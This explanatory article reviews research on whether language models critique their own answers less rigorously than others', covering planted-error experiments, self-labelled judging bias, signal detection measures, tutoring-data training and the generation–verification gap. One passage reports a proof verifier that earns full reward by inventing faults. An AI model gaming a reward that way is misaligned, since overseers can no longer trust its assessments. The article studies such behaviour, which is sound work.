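# Critiquing others versus critiquing oneself in language models

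## What counts as a model's own text, and what counts as criticism

People use large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, both to write text and to find mistakes in text. The text they check may be a user's essay, a colleague's code, or an answer the model itself gave a moment earlier. Several experiments, mostly on models released in 2024 and 2025, suggest that models are worse at criticising their own answers than other people's.

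In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted wrong lines such as "5 × 16 = 96" (the correct product is 80) in the reasoning of nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and told each model to audit its reasoning. They also gave each model an identical copy of the line in a message from the user. In most of their settings, the models pointed out the error much more often when it came from the user.

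The experimenters wrote the line and put it where a model's own words normally go. The result therefore may not show how models treat their own work, though it appears to. Whether such a text counts as the model's own depends on how a conversation reaches the model.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each prediction can draw on earlier positions in the text but not on later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). A model that has just produced "5 × 16 = 96" therefore processes that line as part of the text it has to continue, much as it would process a line somebody else had typed.

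In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model never encounters the consequences of its own output at this stage, and so has no incentive to recognise it. A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the name George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a deadline in a gambling law.

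Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate example conversations, then to produce answers that people prefer, and then, by reinforcement learning, to solve tasks whose answers a program can check. They typically include the user's words as context but train the model to produce only the assistant's part of the conversation.

The model receives the whole conversation as one continuous text. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and a role label shows whether the turn belongs to the user, the assistant (the model itself), a tool such as a calculator, or the system, whose turn usually contains the developer's standing instructions. Because these labels are part of the text, anyone who controls the raw input can write words after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model will continue from there. An error placed this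 way is called an injected error. In a simple example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the user asks for 1 + 1, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either at the end of the user's turn or at the start of the assistant's. Only the position of the role marker differs. Most closed commercial models don't give outsiders this much control over the assistant's turn, so Tsui worked mainly with open models.

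Developers also use models as judges, giving the model a text and a scoring guide and using its score in place of a human grader's. Chen and colleagues used a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether every reply explicitly identified the planted line as wrong. A judge may well have to score its own text, which again raises the question of what counts as its own.

### Authorship and attribution

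Authorship refers to which model or person produced a text, while attribution refers to whose text it appears to be, based on a role label or a statement in the prompt. The two are easy to confuse because they nearly always agree in ordinary use. However, a model's own text can be presented as someone else's, or someone else's text as the model's.

| | Shown as the model's own | Shown as somebody else's |
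|---|---|---|
| **The model wrote it** | A user asks the model to check the answer it has just given, in the same conversation | A user copies the model's answer into a new conversation and asks for a review |
| **Somebody else wrote it** | An experimenter writes "5 × 16 = 96" into the assistant's turn | A student pastes homework into a message and asks for corrections |

Copying a model's answer into a new conversation is a practical technique as well as an experimental condition. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends it on the hypothesis that a model will be more critical of its own output when it receives that output as external input.

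Comparing across a row of the table isolates attribution, because only the label on the text changes. Comparing down a column isolates authorship. In everyday use, people compare the model's critique of the student's homework with its check of its own answer, which is a diagonal comparison. Both attribution and authorship change, so a difference in severity could come from either.

Both comparisons can change more than they are meant to. Moving a sentence from the user's turn to the assistant's changes the model's task as well as the label, because the model must now continue a turn already under way instead of replying to someone. Tsui could not vary the two separately, and so makes claims only about "conversational role", not authorship. In comparisons down a column, a different author usually means a different text. A model may lack the knowledge to see the errors in its own answer, since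 it failed to avoid them, while another author's errors may be easier to spot. Researchers can match the texts for difficulty, or have several models criticise their own and one another's work, so that each text is written by one of the critics and judged by all of them.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of actual and stated authorship. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 ready-written sentences, then scored such sets from 1 to 7. The prompt described a set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Scores averaged about 4.9 under the first description and 4.5 under the second, whoever had made the selection. This is convincing evidence that the label affects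 scores, but much weaker evidence that actual authorship does not, because the researchers had deliberately paired selections that the same judge had scored alike without labels, which removed most of any difference that authorship could have made.

Authorship can only matter to a critic if it leaves some trace in the text. Models do not reliably recognize such traces when asked. Laubrock's pilot work took short German chat messages, some by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked the models whether a human or an AI had written each one. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. This tests self-recognition only indirectly, because the models were not asked whether they had written the messages themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey did find a trace in next-token predictions. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers and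 those of four other models under an assistant label, under a user label and with no label. In all three conditions, it predicted the next token more confidently in its own text, and the assistant label raised its confidence further. The version without post-training was not more confident in its own text. Authorship and attribution thus had separate effects on how confidently the model predicted text, which is different from how leniently it would judge that text.

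### Verifying, locating, critiquing and repairing

Suppose the third line of a solution is "5 × 16 = 96" and this error makes the final total wrong. A critic can verify the solution, which here means deciding that it is wrong, and can locate the error in line three. A critique explains that the product is 80, so the total is too high. Repairing the solution means producing a new one with the right total.

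Researchers divide self-correction into parts in slightly different ways. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, describe it as an initial response followed by feedback and refinement. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines three separate tasks for a given problem and solution: judging whether the solution is correct, identifying the step where the first error occurs, and producing a corrected solution. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, make nearly the same division. To locate an error, they prompt the model to find the first step that does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and forbid it to solve the problem again. Neither Li's scheme nor theirs treats critique as a separate task, although *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*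 (2022) had already measured it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad.

The distinction matters because a model can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. Training can encourage bad reasons, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because a verifier rewarded only for matching the experts' score can receive the full reward for assessing a flawed proof while inventing faults. They added a second model to check whether the reported faults existed. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the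 accuracy of the scores did not change.

Locating the fault in a proof is complicated because the first error is often not the one that invalidates it. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read each proof to the end and mark fatal errors separately from those that a small correction would fix.

A model can also correct an answer without criticising it. Li asked three older models about their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 43 when told to check its work and fix any errors. Presumably it often solved the problem again and happened to get it right. Chen and colleagues also saw models recompute the right answer without mentioning the planted line. Final-answer accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model criticises.

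In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions, a detection rate eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. However, the measure covers only wrong solutions, so a model that answered "incorrect" to everything would get a perfect score.

### What it means to apply the same standard

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes a critic's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the critic tells faulty text from sound text, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it objects.

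To measure both, an experimenter needs sound texts as well as faulty ones. A flagged fault is a hit, and H is the share of faulty texts that the critic flags. A flagged sound text is a false alarm, and F is the share of sound texts that the critic flags. The theory supposes that every text gives the critic some amount of evidence of a fault. The amounts for sound and for faulty texts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the faulty texts higher on average, and the critic objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

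d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the critic is biased against objecting.

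An invented critic shows how the formulas work:

| | Faulty texts flagged (H) | Sound texts flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' text | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Its own text | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

This critic distinguishes faulty text from sound text almost equally well whether the text is its own or someone else's, but it flags its own less readily. It misses more of its own mistakes (50%, against 20% of other people's), but it also raises far fewer false alarms about its own text, so d′ is nearly the same in both cases. If its threshold for its own text moved back to the midpoint, it would flag about 79% of the faulty texts and 21% of the sound ones, close to its rates for other people's texts.

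Now suppose that the critic had flagged 50% of its own faulty texts and still 20% of the sound ones. Its d′ would be 0.84, half the previous value. The hit rate is the same as before, but this critic does have trouble telling its good work from its bad. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise its hits to about 66%, but its false alarms would rise almost as much, to about 34%. A critic holds its own text to the same standard if it keeps the same criterion, but it can still miss more of its own faults if its sensitivity is lower for its own text.

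Differences of this kind occur in real models. In the proof-checking test of Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting flagged 73.3% of invalid proofs and 21.1% of valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 37.9% and 3.6%. On the benchmark's combined score for verdicts GPT-5.5 is far ahead, at 76.0 to 54.4. The formulas give a different picture. Sensitivity is about 1.42 for GPT-5.5 and 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the criterion is 0.09 and 1.05. The two tell valid from invalid proofs about equally well, and Claude Opus 4.8 is much more lenient. (This compares two critics on one set of proofs. It does not bear on how either treats its own.)

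Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples, so zero on one collection of texts is not zero on another. If the faults in a model's own texts are subtler than those in the comparison texts, its values of c for the two sets are not strictly comparable. The problem is smallest when the texts are identical and only the attribution changes. A preference for a particular answer word can also look like leniency. Dong and colleagues asked models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution turned out to be a preference for the word "No". The same check would work on a critic that favours the word "correct".

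Many experiments on self-correction cannot separate a model's sensitivity to errors from its criterion for accepting a text. Tsui's main score, for instance, compares a model's success rates when the same error appears in the user's turn and in its own, and every text scored contains an error. A lower success rate in the model's own turn could reflect either poorer sensitivity or a more lenient criterion. Distinguishing the two would require also testing error-free texts in both positions.

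## How tutoring dialogues train both the tutor's and the learner's part

In a tutoring dialogue, the learner makes mistakes and the tutor corrects them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict both parts, so the model could pick up the tutor's skill at correcting and also the learner's habit of leaving mistakes for somebody else to correct. Picking up that habit would help to explain why models miss errors in their own turn that they notice in a user's.

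### Predicting both speakers

Suppose a pretraining document contains a transcript in which a tutor asks for 5 × 16, the learner answers 96, and the tutor suggests adding 5 × 10 and 5 × 6. The model has to predict all of it. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular speakers, writes in its standard form:

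L = −Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability the model gave that token from all the text before it. The sum covers every token in the document, including the learner's "96" and the speakers' names.

If the model gave "96" a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss (with natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.2 would reduce this to about 1.6. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely after that question and the learner's name, just as it makes the hint more likely after the tutor's name. The model learns to write both as a tutor, who corrects, and as a learner, who tries, makes mistakes and receives corrections. The names help it keep the two apart.

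In post-training, where developers usually train only on the assistant's part, the sum covers fewer tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open post-training datasets, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The factor mⱼ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. *Command A* (2025) describes the same practice for a commercial model. According to Lambert, some developers count every assistant turn in a long conversation, while others count only the last.

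If developers use a tutoring dialogue this way, with the tutor as the assistant, the learner's "96" no longer adds to the loss. This step therefore gives the model more practice correcting someone else as the tutor, but none correcting its own answers.

### An illustrative corpus

Imagine a collection of transcripts with 1,000 learner errors. The tutor corrects 900 of them, the learner corrects 50 unprompted, and nobody corrects the other 50. Let q be the probability the model gives to the learner correcting an error unprompted. The average loss on this one prediction is

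−[0.05 ln q + 0.95 ln(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest, at about 0.20, when q is 0.05. A model that expected learners to correct themselves as often as tutors correct them would set q to 0.9 and have a loss of 2.19. The same reasoning applies to the tutor's corrections, so the best predictor reproduces both rates, 90% for the tutor and 5% for the learner.

Ten times as much text of this kind would contain 10,000 errors and 500 unprompted self-corrections. The model could estimate the 5% more precisely, but it would have no reason to raise it. (A good predictor would not use 5% everywhere. It might expect a self-correction more often from a careful learner than from a careless one, but its predictions would still average 5% over the whole collection.)

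Tutors' own mistakes could supply better examples of self-correction, but they are rare. For *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), 91 people with teaching experience tutored a simulated pupil in school mathematics. The pupil was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, given a wrong solution to defend. Experts rated a sample of the tutors' replies and judged 98% correct. At that rate, the dataset's roughly 14,200 exchanges would contain fewer than 300 faulty tutor replies, and tutors would go on to correct only some of their own errors. By contrast, all 2,861 dialogues start from a learner's error.

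Tutoring dialogues give a chat assistant little guidance on what to do after it makes a mistake. The assistant usually writes as an expert, like the tutor, but tutors rarely make a mistake and then correct themselves. The learner makes most of the mistakes, and mostly waits for the tutor to correct them.

Learners in these dialogues often reach the right answer, but usually after a hint. Macina and colleagues list "seeking self correction" as one of the teaching moves, as in "Are you sure you need to add here?" The tutors judged that they had resolved the pupil's confusion in almost 89% of conversations, in about 75% mainly through questions and in about 14% by giving most of the answer away. Text like this has many examples of a speaker revising an answer after being challenged. Training on it could also lead a model to treat the challenge itself as evidence of a mistake, since tutors mostly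 ask such questions when there is one, and the model would then revise correct answers too.

The invented corpus shows that more tutoring text doesn't necessarily make a model correct itself more often. Such text might still help, because a model could combine the tutor's standards with examples from elsewhere, such as text in which a speaker catches their own mistake.

### Vygotsky on regulation by others

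The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children turn guidance from other people into self-guidance. He wrote that every function in a child's cultural development "appears twice: first, on the social level", and later within the child (reprinted in *Quotations from VYGOTSKY*, 2012). For example, a parent talks a child through a task. The child then repeats the instructions aloud while working, and eventually only thinks them.

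The middle stage is now usually called private speech. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who had described it earlier, called it egocentric speech. Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speaking*, a reply to Piaget, draws its evidence from children facing a difficulty. Younger children talked to themselves when they were trying to understand a situation, find a solution or plan what to do. Older children paused in silence and then solved the problem. When asked what they had been thinking, the older children gave answers much like the younger children's talk, so Vygotsky inferred that they were carrying out the same mental operations silently.

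In this theory, the change is not automatic. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, holds that the connection between thought and word forms during development and is not there from the start. Elsewhere he argued that people gain deliberate control of a mental function only after using it spontaneously for some time. By analogy, a model would need the tutor voice before it could use that voice to critique its own work, but having the voice would not be enough.

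The model's training also differs from the child's experience. The adult corrects what the child has just done, whereas a model in pretraining predicts how a tutor corrected someone else. Transcripts also record people guiding one another, but they rarely record a child muttering over a puzzle and can't record silent thought. A model trained on them therefore gets many examples of the social stage that Vygotsky described, but few of the self-guidance it turns into.

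### The argument for models, premise by premise

The case for expecting tutoring text to produce self-correction can be set out in four premises:

1. The text contains standards for recognising and correcting mistakes.
2. The model learns those standards by predicting the text.
3. The model can apply them in the tutor voice, to somebody else's work.
4. The model also applies them when the text is its own.

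One objection to the claim that the text contains standards is that good tutors often don't state them. In MathDial, 37% of the tutors' turns were questions that steer the pupil towards the next step, and the least common type of move was telling the pupil the answer or the method. A model is therefore trained on questions like "Can you calculate the total?" more often than on explanations of what went wrong. The claim is still probably the safest of the four premises, because textbooks, forums and code reviews also explain mistakes.

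It is less certain that the model learns the standards, because it can often predict a correction without checking anything. If most learners' first answers in a corpus are wrong, "Are you sure?" is a good guess after any of them. Macina and colleagues found some evidence that their tutor models relied on being given the answer. They trained Flan-T5, a small Google model, to produce the tutor's next reply, and scored it by word overlap with the human tutor's reply. The model scored 8.0 with the dialogue alone, 8.3 when the pupil's wrong solution was added, and 9.5 when the correct solution was added instead. Word overlap is a crude measure of tutoring, and the dialogue often repeats the pupil's solution anyway. But a model checking its own answer normally isn't given the correct solution.

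Skill at playing the tutor may also fail to carry over to new material. The same Flan-T5 model scored 11.3 on problems from its training dialogues and 6.9 on new problems. This objection has weakened since 2023. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested often pointed out a planted error when it came in a user's message, so they could apply the relevant standard to someone else's text.

None of this supports the last premise, that the model applies its standards to its own text. In a tutoring transcript, the person who errs and the person who corrects are nearly always different people, and training loss is lower when the model keeps these roles separate. A model could learn every standard in the text, apply each one flawlessly as the tutor, and still produce self-corrections only 5% of the time when continuing the learner's turns. Supporting the last premise requires separate experiments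 that compare how the same model treats its own text and other people's. They need to test the effects of both who wrote the text and whom it is attributed to.

### What pretraining on dialogues improved

In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) tested what dialogue adds to pretraining. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of about 14 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct rewrite short passages as conversations. Their prompts covered seven styles: two students, a teacher and a student, two professors, a debate, joint problem solving, an interview, and a layman questioning an expert. Rewriting a subset of 4 billion tokens in all seven styles produced 43 billion tokens of conversation. They also rewrote the full collection, only as talk between two students, which added 21 billion tokens, for 64 billion in total.

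The researchers then continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about two thirds of them mathematical text. Only the mathematical text differed between versions, though all versions drew on the same subset of OpenWebMath. The researchers used the ordinary pretraining loss, so the model had to predict what every speaker said. The table gives each version's scores, in per cent, on school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU).

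| Mathematical text used | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 12.96 | 4.92 | 45.91 |
| Paraphrased web pages | 11.68 | 5.46 | 46.17 |
| Two professors | 13.50 | 4.52 | 45.25 |
| Layman and expert | 17.74 | 5.46 | 48.87 |
| Interview | 20.92 | 5.86 | 46.99 |
| Two students | 21.30 | 6.20 | 48.77 |
| Teacher and student | 22.74 | 5.96 | 47.93 |
| Debate | 23.96 | 6.12 | 47.61 |
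| Problem solving | 24.72 | 6.16 | 47.74 |
| All seven styles | 26.38 | 7.22 | 50.21 |

Training on all seven conversation styles together raised the model's score by 13.42 points on GSM8K and 2.30 on MATH, compared with training on the original pages. The largest gain on MMLU, 4.55 points, came from a different mixture that placed each original passage before its seven conversations. The gains do not depend entirely on having a large model write the dialogues, since the trained model still scored 22.37 on GSM8K when the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the problem-solving conversations.

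Conversations between two professors were hardly better as training data than the original pages, and on MATH and MMLU they were slightly worse. Akter and colleagues suggest that two experts take too much for granted and so explain too little. The professors' conversations were also the closest in wording to the source pages. They averaged 452 tokens, the same as the far more useful conversations between two students, so length cannot explain the result. But a larger gap in knowledge was not always better. The layman and the expert are the furthest apart, yet their conversations gave the smallest GSM8K gain of the other six styles. The researchers infer that an explicit gap helps most with general knowledge, and that working through a problem together helps most with mathematics.

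None of this measured self-correction. The benchmarks score answers to questions, and the researchers never asked the model to find what was wrong with a faulty solution, whether its own or someone else's. They also didn't design the dialogues around mistakes. For the teacher-and-student style, they asked for a student who "has questions about the context" and a teacher who solves them step by step. In the example they print, about a graph of a chemical reaction, the student answers every question correctly and the teacher confirms each answer.

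Two of their other printed examples contain mistakes that nobody corrects. In the first, two professors need to find how many kilograms, x, of an alloy that is 60% tin should be added to 100 kg of one that is 25% tin to make a mixture that is between 40% and 50% tin. The mixture contains 25 + 0.6x kg of tin in a total of 100 + x kg, so x must be between 75 and 250. One professor chooses 80 to 240 without working it out, and the other agrees and congratulates him. In the second example, two students notice that the margins of error of two opinion polls do not overlap. They conclude that the lower poll is wrong, although the higher one could be wrong instead.

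These two examples come from an enormous collection and don't show how common such errors are. But the researchers' only filter removed very short conversations, so it would not have caught these errors. In a check of 20 passages, human annotators rated the conversations 98% correct, but they were judging whether the numbers and facts matched the source page, not whether the reasoning was sound. Text like this could be worse for self-correction than a tutoring transcript, because the second speaker endorses the error.

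### How well models play each part

Models of 2023 were poor tutors without special training. The experts who rated MathDial's human tutors judged only 43% of ChatGPT's replies correct. Two versions of Flan-T5 reached about 90% after training on the tutors' turns. The models also tutored the simulated pupil for up to ten turns. With ChatGPT, the pupil reached the right answer in 53% of conversations, but ChatGPT gave the answer away first in 32%. These figures were 39% and 4% with the smaller Flan-T5 model, and 82% and 4% in the human tutors' conversations. This is good evidence that training on tutors' turns improves tutoring, at least in small, old models. However, the models were tested only on correcting the pupil's errors, not their own.

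In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) trained separate models to play the tutor and the student. They used data from more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions at Polygence, a tutoring company that two of the three authors run. They trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on the students' turns to simulate a student, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the sessions to act as tutors. In conversations with GPT-4, the simulated student averaged 66 words a turn before training, while real students averaged about 26. Training brought the simulated student's average closer to that of real students. The trained tutors were briefer and roughly doubled the student's share of the conversation.

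These are measures of conversational style, and the researchers did not test whether either model noticed mistakes. They also had another model correct the transcripts' grammar and make the dialogue more coherent. This may have removed some of the moments when speakers broke off and corrected themselves, which are the examples a self-correcting model would need most.

Students' mistakes may be harder for language models to imitate than tutoring, although Perczel and colleagues expected students to be easier to imitate than tutors because students, like language models, mostly follow instructions. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 1,900 real online mathematics chats between human tutors and middle-school students, had models write the student's next message at each point, and compared it with the real one. Where the student had made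 an error, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, made the same error in about 1% to 3% of cases. Small Llama models trained on the students' turns did so in 5% to 8%. Even when GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, it reproduced the error only 19% of the time.

Low scores are partly unavoidable, since nobody could predict exactly which mistake a particular child will make next. The overall rates are more informative. The instructed models gave correct answers too often, while the trained models came much closer to the real mix of right and wrong answers. This fits the illustrative corpus, in which a good predictor matches how often learners err without knowing which error comes next. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study of programming, in which GPT-4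 produced an unrealistic mix of bugs by default but a realistic one when the researchers told it which bugs were common and how often they occurred.

By default, then, a chat model doesn't write much like a learner, at least in how often it makes mistakes. Researchers have studied the learner's voice far less than the tutor's. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) notes that work with language models had focused almost exclusively on tutors' turns, and that Google produced students' turns for its LearnLM tutor by prompting a model to make a mistake. Some of the learner errors in newer training text are therefore a model's predictions of what a learner would get wrong.

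Training a model on the learner's part can make it less accurate on ordinary questions. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, on 648 biology tutoring dialogues. One version learned to predict only the students' turns and another only the tutors'. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on the students' turns lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 53.2% to 40.6%, while training on the tutors' turns lowered it only to 52.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the score fell from 50.3% to 36.9% after training on the students' turns and rose slightly after training on the tutors'.

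MMLU scores barely changed in either version, so the student version had probably not lost much knowledge. It seems to have answered like a student even when not asked to. In a third version, Sonkar and colleagues placed special markers around every student turn so that the model could tell when to write like a student. This recovered part of the loss, with scores of 45.5% on ARC and 44.8% on TruthfulQA. Marking student turns can evidently help keep the student's style out of a model's other answers, but it did so only partly in this experiment.

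## Checking an answer versus producing one: the generation–verification gap

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model could catch many of its own mistakes even if its training text contained few examples of self-correction. Developers rely on this idea when they have a model write many answers and score them, then train it on the answers with high scores. This only works if the model scores its right answers higher than its wrong ones.

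*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation–verification gap as the improvement from the scoring step alone, before any training. The gap depends on the answers as well as the checker, and it can be small even for a checker that judges its own answers and others' by the same standard. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that a model goes easy on its own work.

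### Defining the gap

Let f be the generator, the model that writes the answers, and g the verifier, the model that scores them. J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers, which for mathematics problems is simply the share that are right. The verifier doesn't know the true quality, so it gives each answer a score of its own, and a weighting rule turns that score into a weight. The simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to answers above some threshold and 0 to the rest, which amounts to throwing the rest away. The gap is the resulting change in average quality:

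gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

When one model both generates and verifies answers, f and g are the same. The gap is positive if, on each question, right answers tend to get more weight than wrong ones.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator writes five answers. Three give the correct $10, one gives $6, and one gives $8 after adding an imaginary bonus. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 one. It rejects the $6 answer and the third correct answer, even though that answer's working is sound. Two of the three accepted answers are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points, even though the verifier misjudges two of the five answers.

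The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question, then averages over the questions. In the example, the largest possible gain is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 0.17. Song and colleagues introduced it because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few mistakes are likely to be subtle.

### How the gap varies between models

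Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, and a verifier scored each answer once. Most questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Akter and colleagues also used both sets.

The researchers compared several ways of scoring answers. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability that the verifier assigns to the label "Correct". In chain-of-thought verification, the verifier explains its judgement and then gives either a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the verifier compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance to the next round. Multiple-choice verification was less reliable than chain-of-thought verification. Some medium-sized models gained nothing from the multiple-choice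 method, while chain-of-thought verification always helped medium-sized and larger models.

The researchers also had models score one another's answers. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K with multiple-choice verification. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
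| 0.5B | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
| 1.5B | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
| 7B | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
| 72B | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

The 72B verifier raised the accuracy of the 0.5B model's answers by 24.91 points, but raised the accuracy of its own by only 2.38. Song and colleagues argue that a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect, which would explain the difference without assuming that the model is more lenient with itself than with others. A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so there are fewer for the filter to remove.

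Comparing verifiers on the same set of answers avoids this problem, and the results give no consistent sign that models are especially bad at checking themselves. On the 7B model's answers, the two smaller verifiers gained 4.88 and 5.29 points, slightly more than the 4.66 that the 7B model gained by checking them itself, which could reflect particular trouble detecting its own errors. But when the verifiers gave marks from 1 to 10 instead, the 7B model gained 1.97 points on its own answers, more than either smaller model did. The 72B model was the best verifier of its own answers under both methods. However, the verifiers differ so much in ability that these comparisons could hide a modest effect.

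### The same standard can produce different gaps

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Given 100 answers from a generator that is right half the time, it keeps 45 right and 15 wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers rises from 50% to 75%. Given 100 answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time, it keeps 81 right and 3 wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 96.4%.

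| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 0.64 |

If the stronger generator and the verifier were the same model, its gap on its own answers would be about a quarter of its gap on the 50% generator's answers, even with no leniency toward its own. Its relative gap would be larger on its own answers, which would wrongly suggest that the model is stricter with itself.

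In general, if a generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

accuracy after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is three in this example. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1. The relative gap therefore grows with the generator's accuracy even when the verifier stays the same. Song and colleagues also found that, with some verification methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. Larger models may well be better checkers, but they also answer more accurately, which by itself would raise the relative gap.

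Leniency can reduce the gap. The invented critic in the first section accepted 80% of other people's sound texts and 20% of their faulty ones, but 95% of its own sound texts and 50% of its own faulty ones. If half the texts are sound in both cases, filtering raises the share of sound texts from 50% to 80% for other people's texts, but only to 65.5% for its own. The gap falls from 30 points to 15.5, although the critic's sensitivity is nearly the same for both. A critic with no leniency and about half the sensitivity would produce the same 15.5-point gap if it accepted 65.5% of sound texts and 34.5% of faulty ones. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether leniency or low sensitivity reduced it.

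Another reason the multiple-choice results in the Qwen-2 table can't show general leniency is that, for these, Song and colleagues kept a fixed share of the answers, those with the highest scores. If the 72B model had raised its scores for all its own answers equally, the same answers would have been kept and the gap would not have changed.

When models marked their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common mark was 10 for every model, which Song and colleagues describe as self-bias. But a verifier that gives every model's answers a 10 would produce the same pattern, so this is not evidence that a judge prefers its own answers.

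### What happens when a model filters its answers repeatedly

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers that passed the filter, then repeated the procedure with the newly trained models. On GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. With multiple-choice verification, this took one round.

Checking accounted for only part of the improvement in accuracy. Training also taught the 7B and 14B models to give their answers in the required format, which raised their scores after the first round above what filtering alone could explain. A model's improvement after training on its own output is therefore a poor measure of how well it checks that output.

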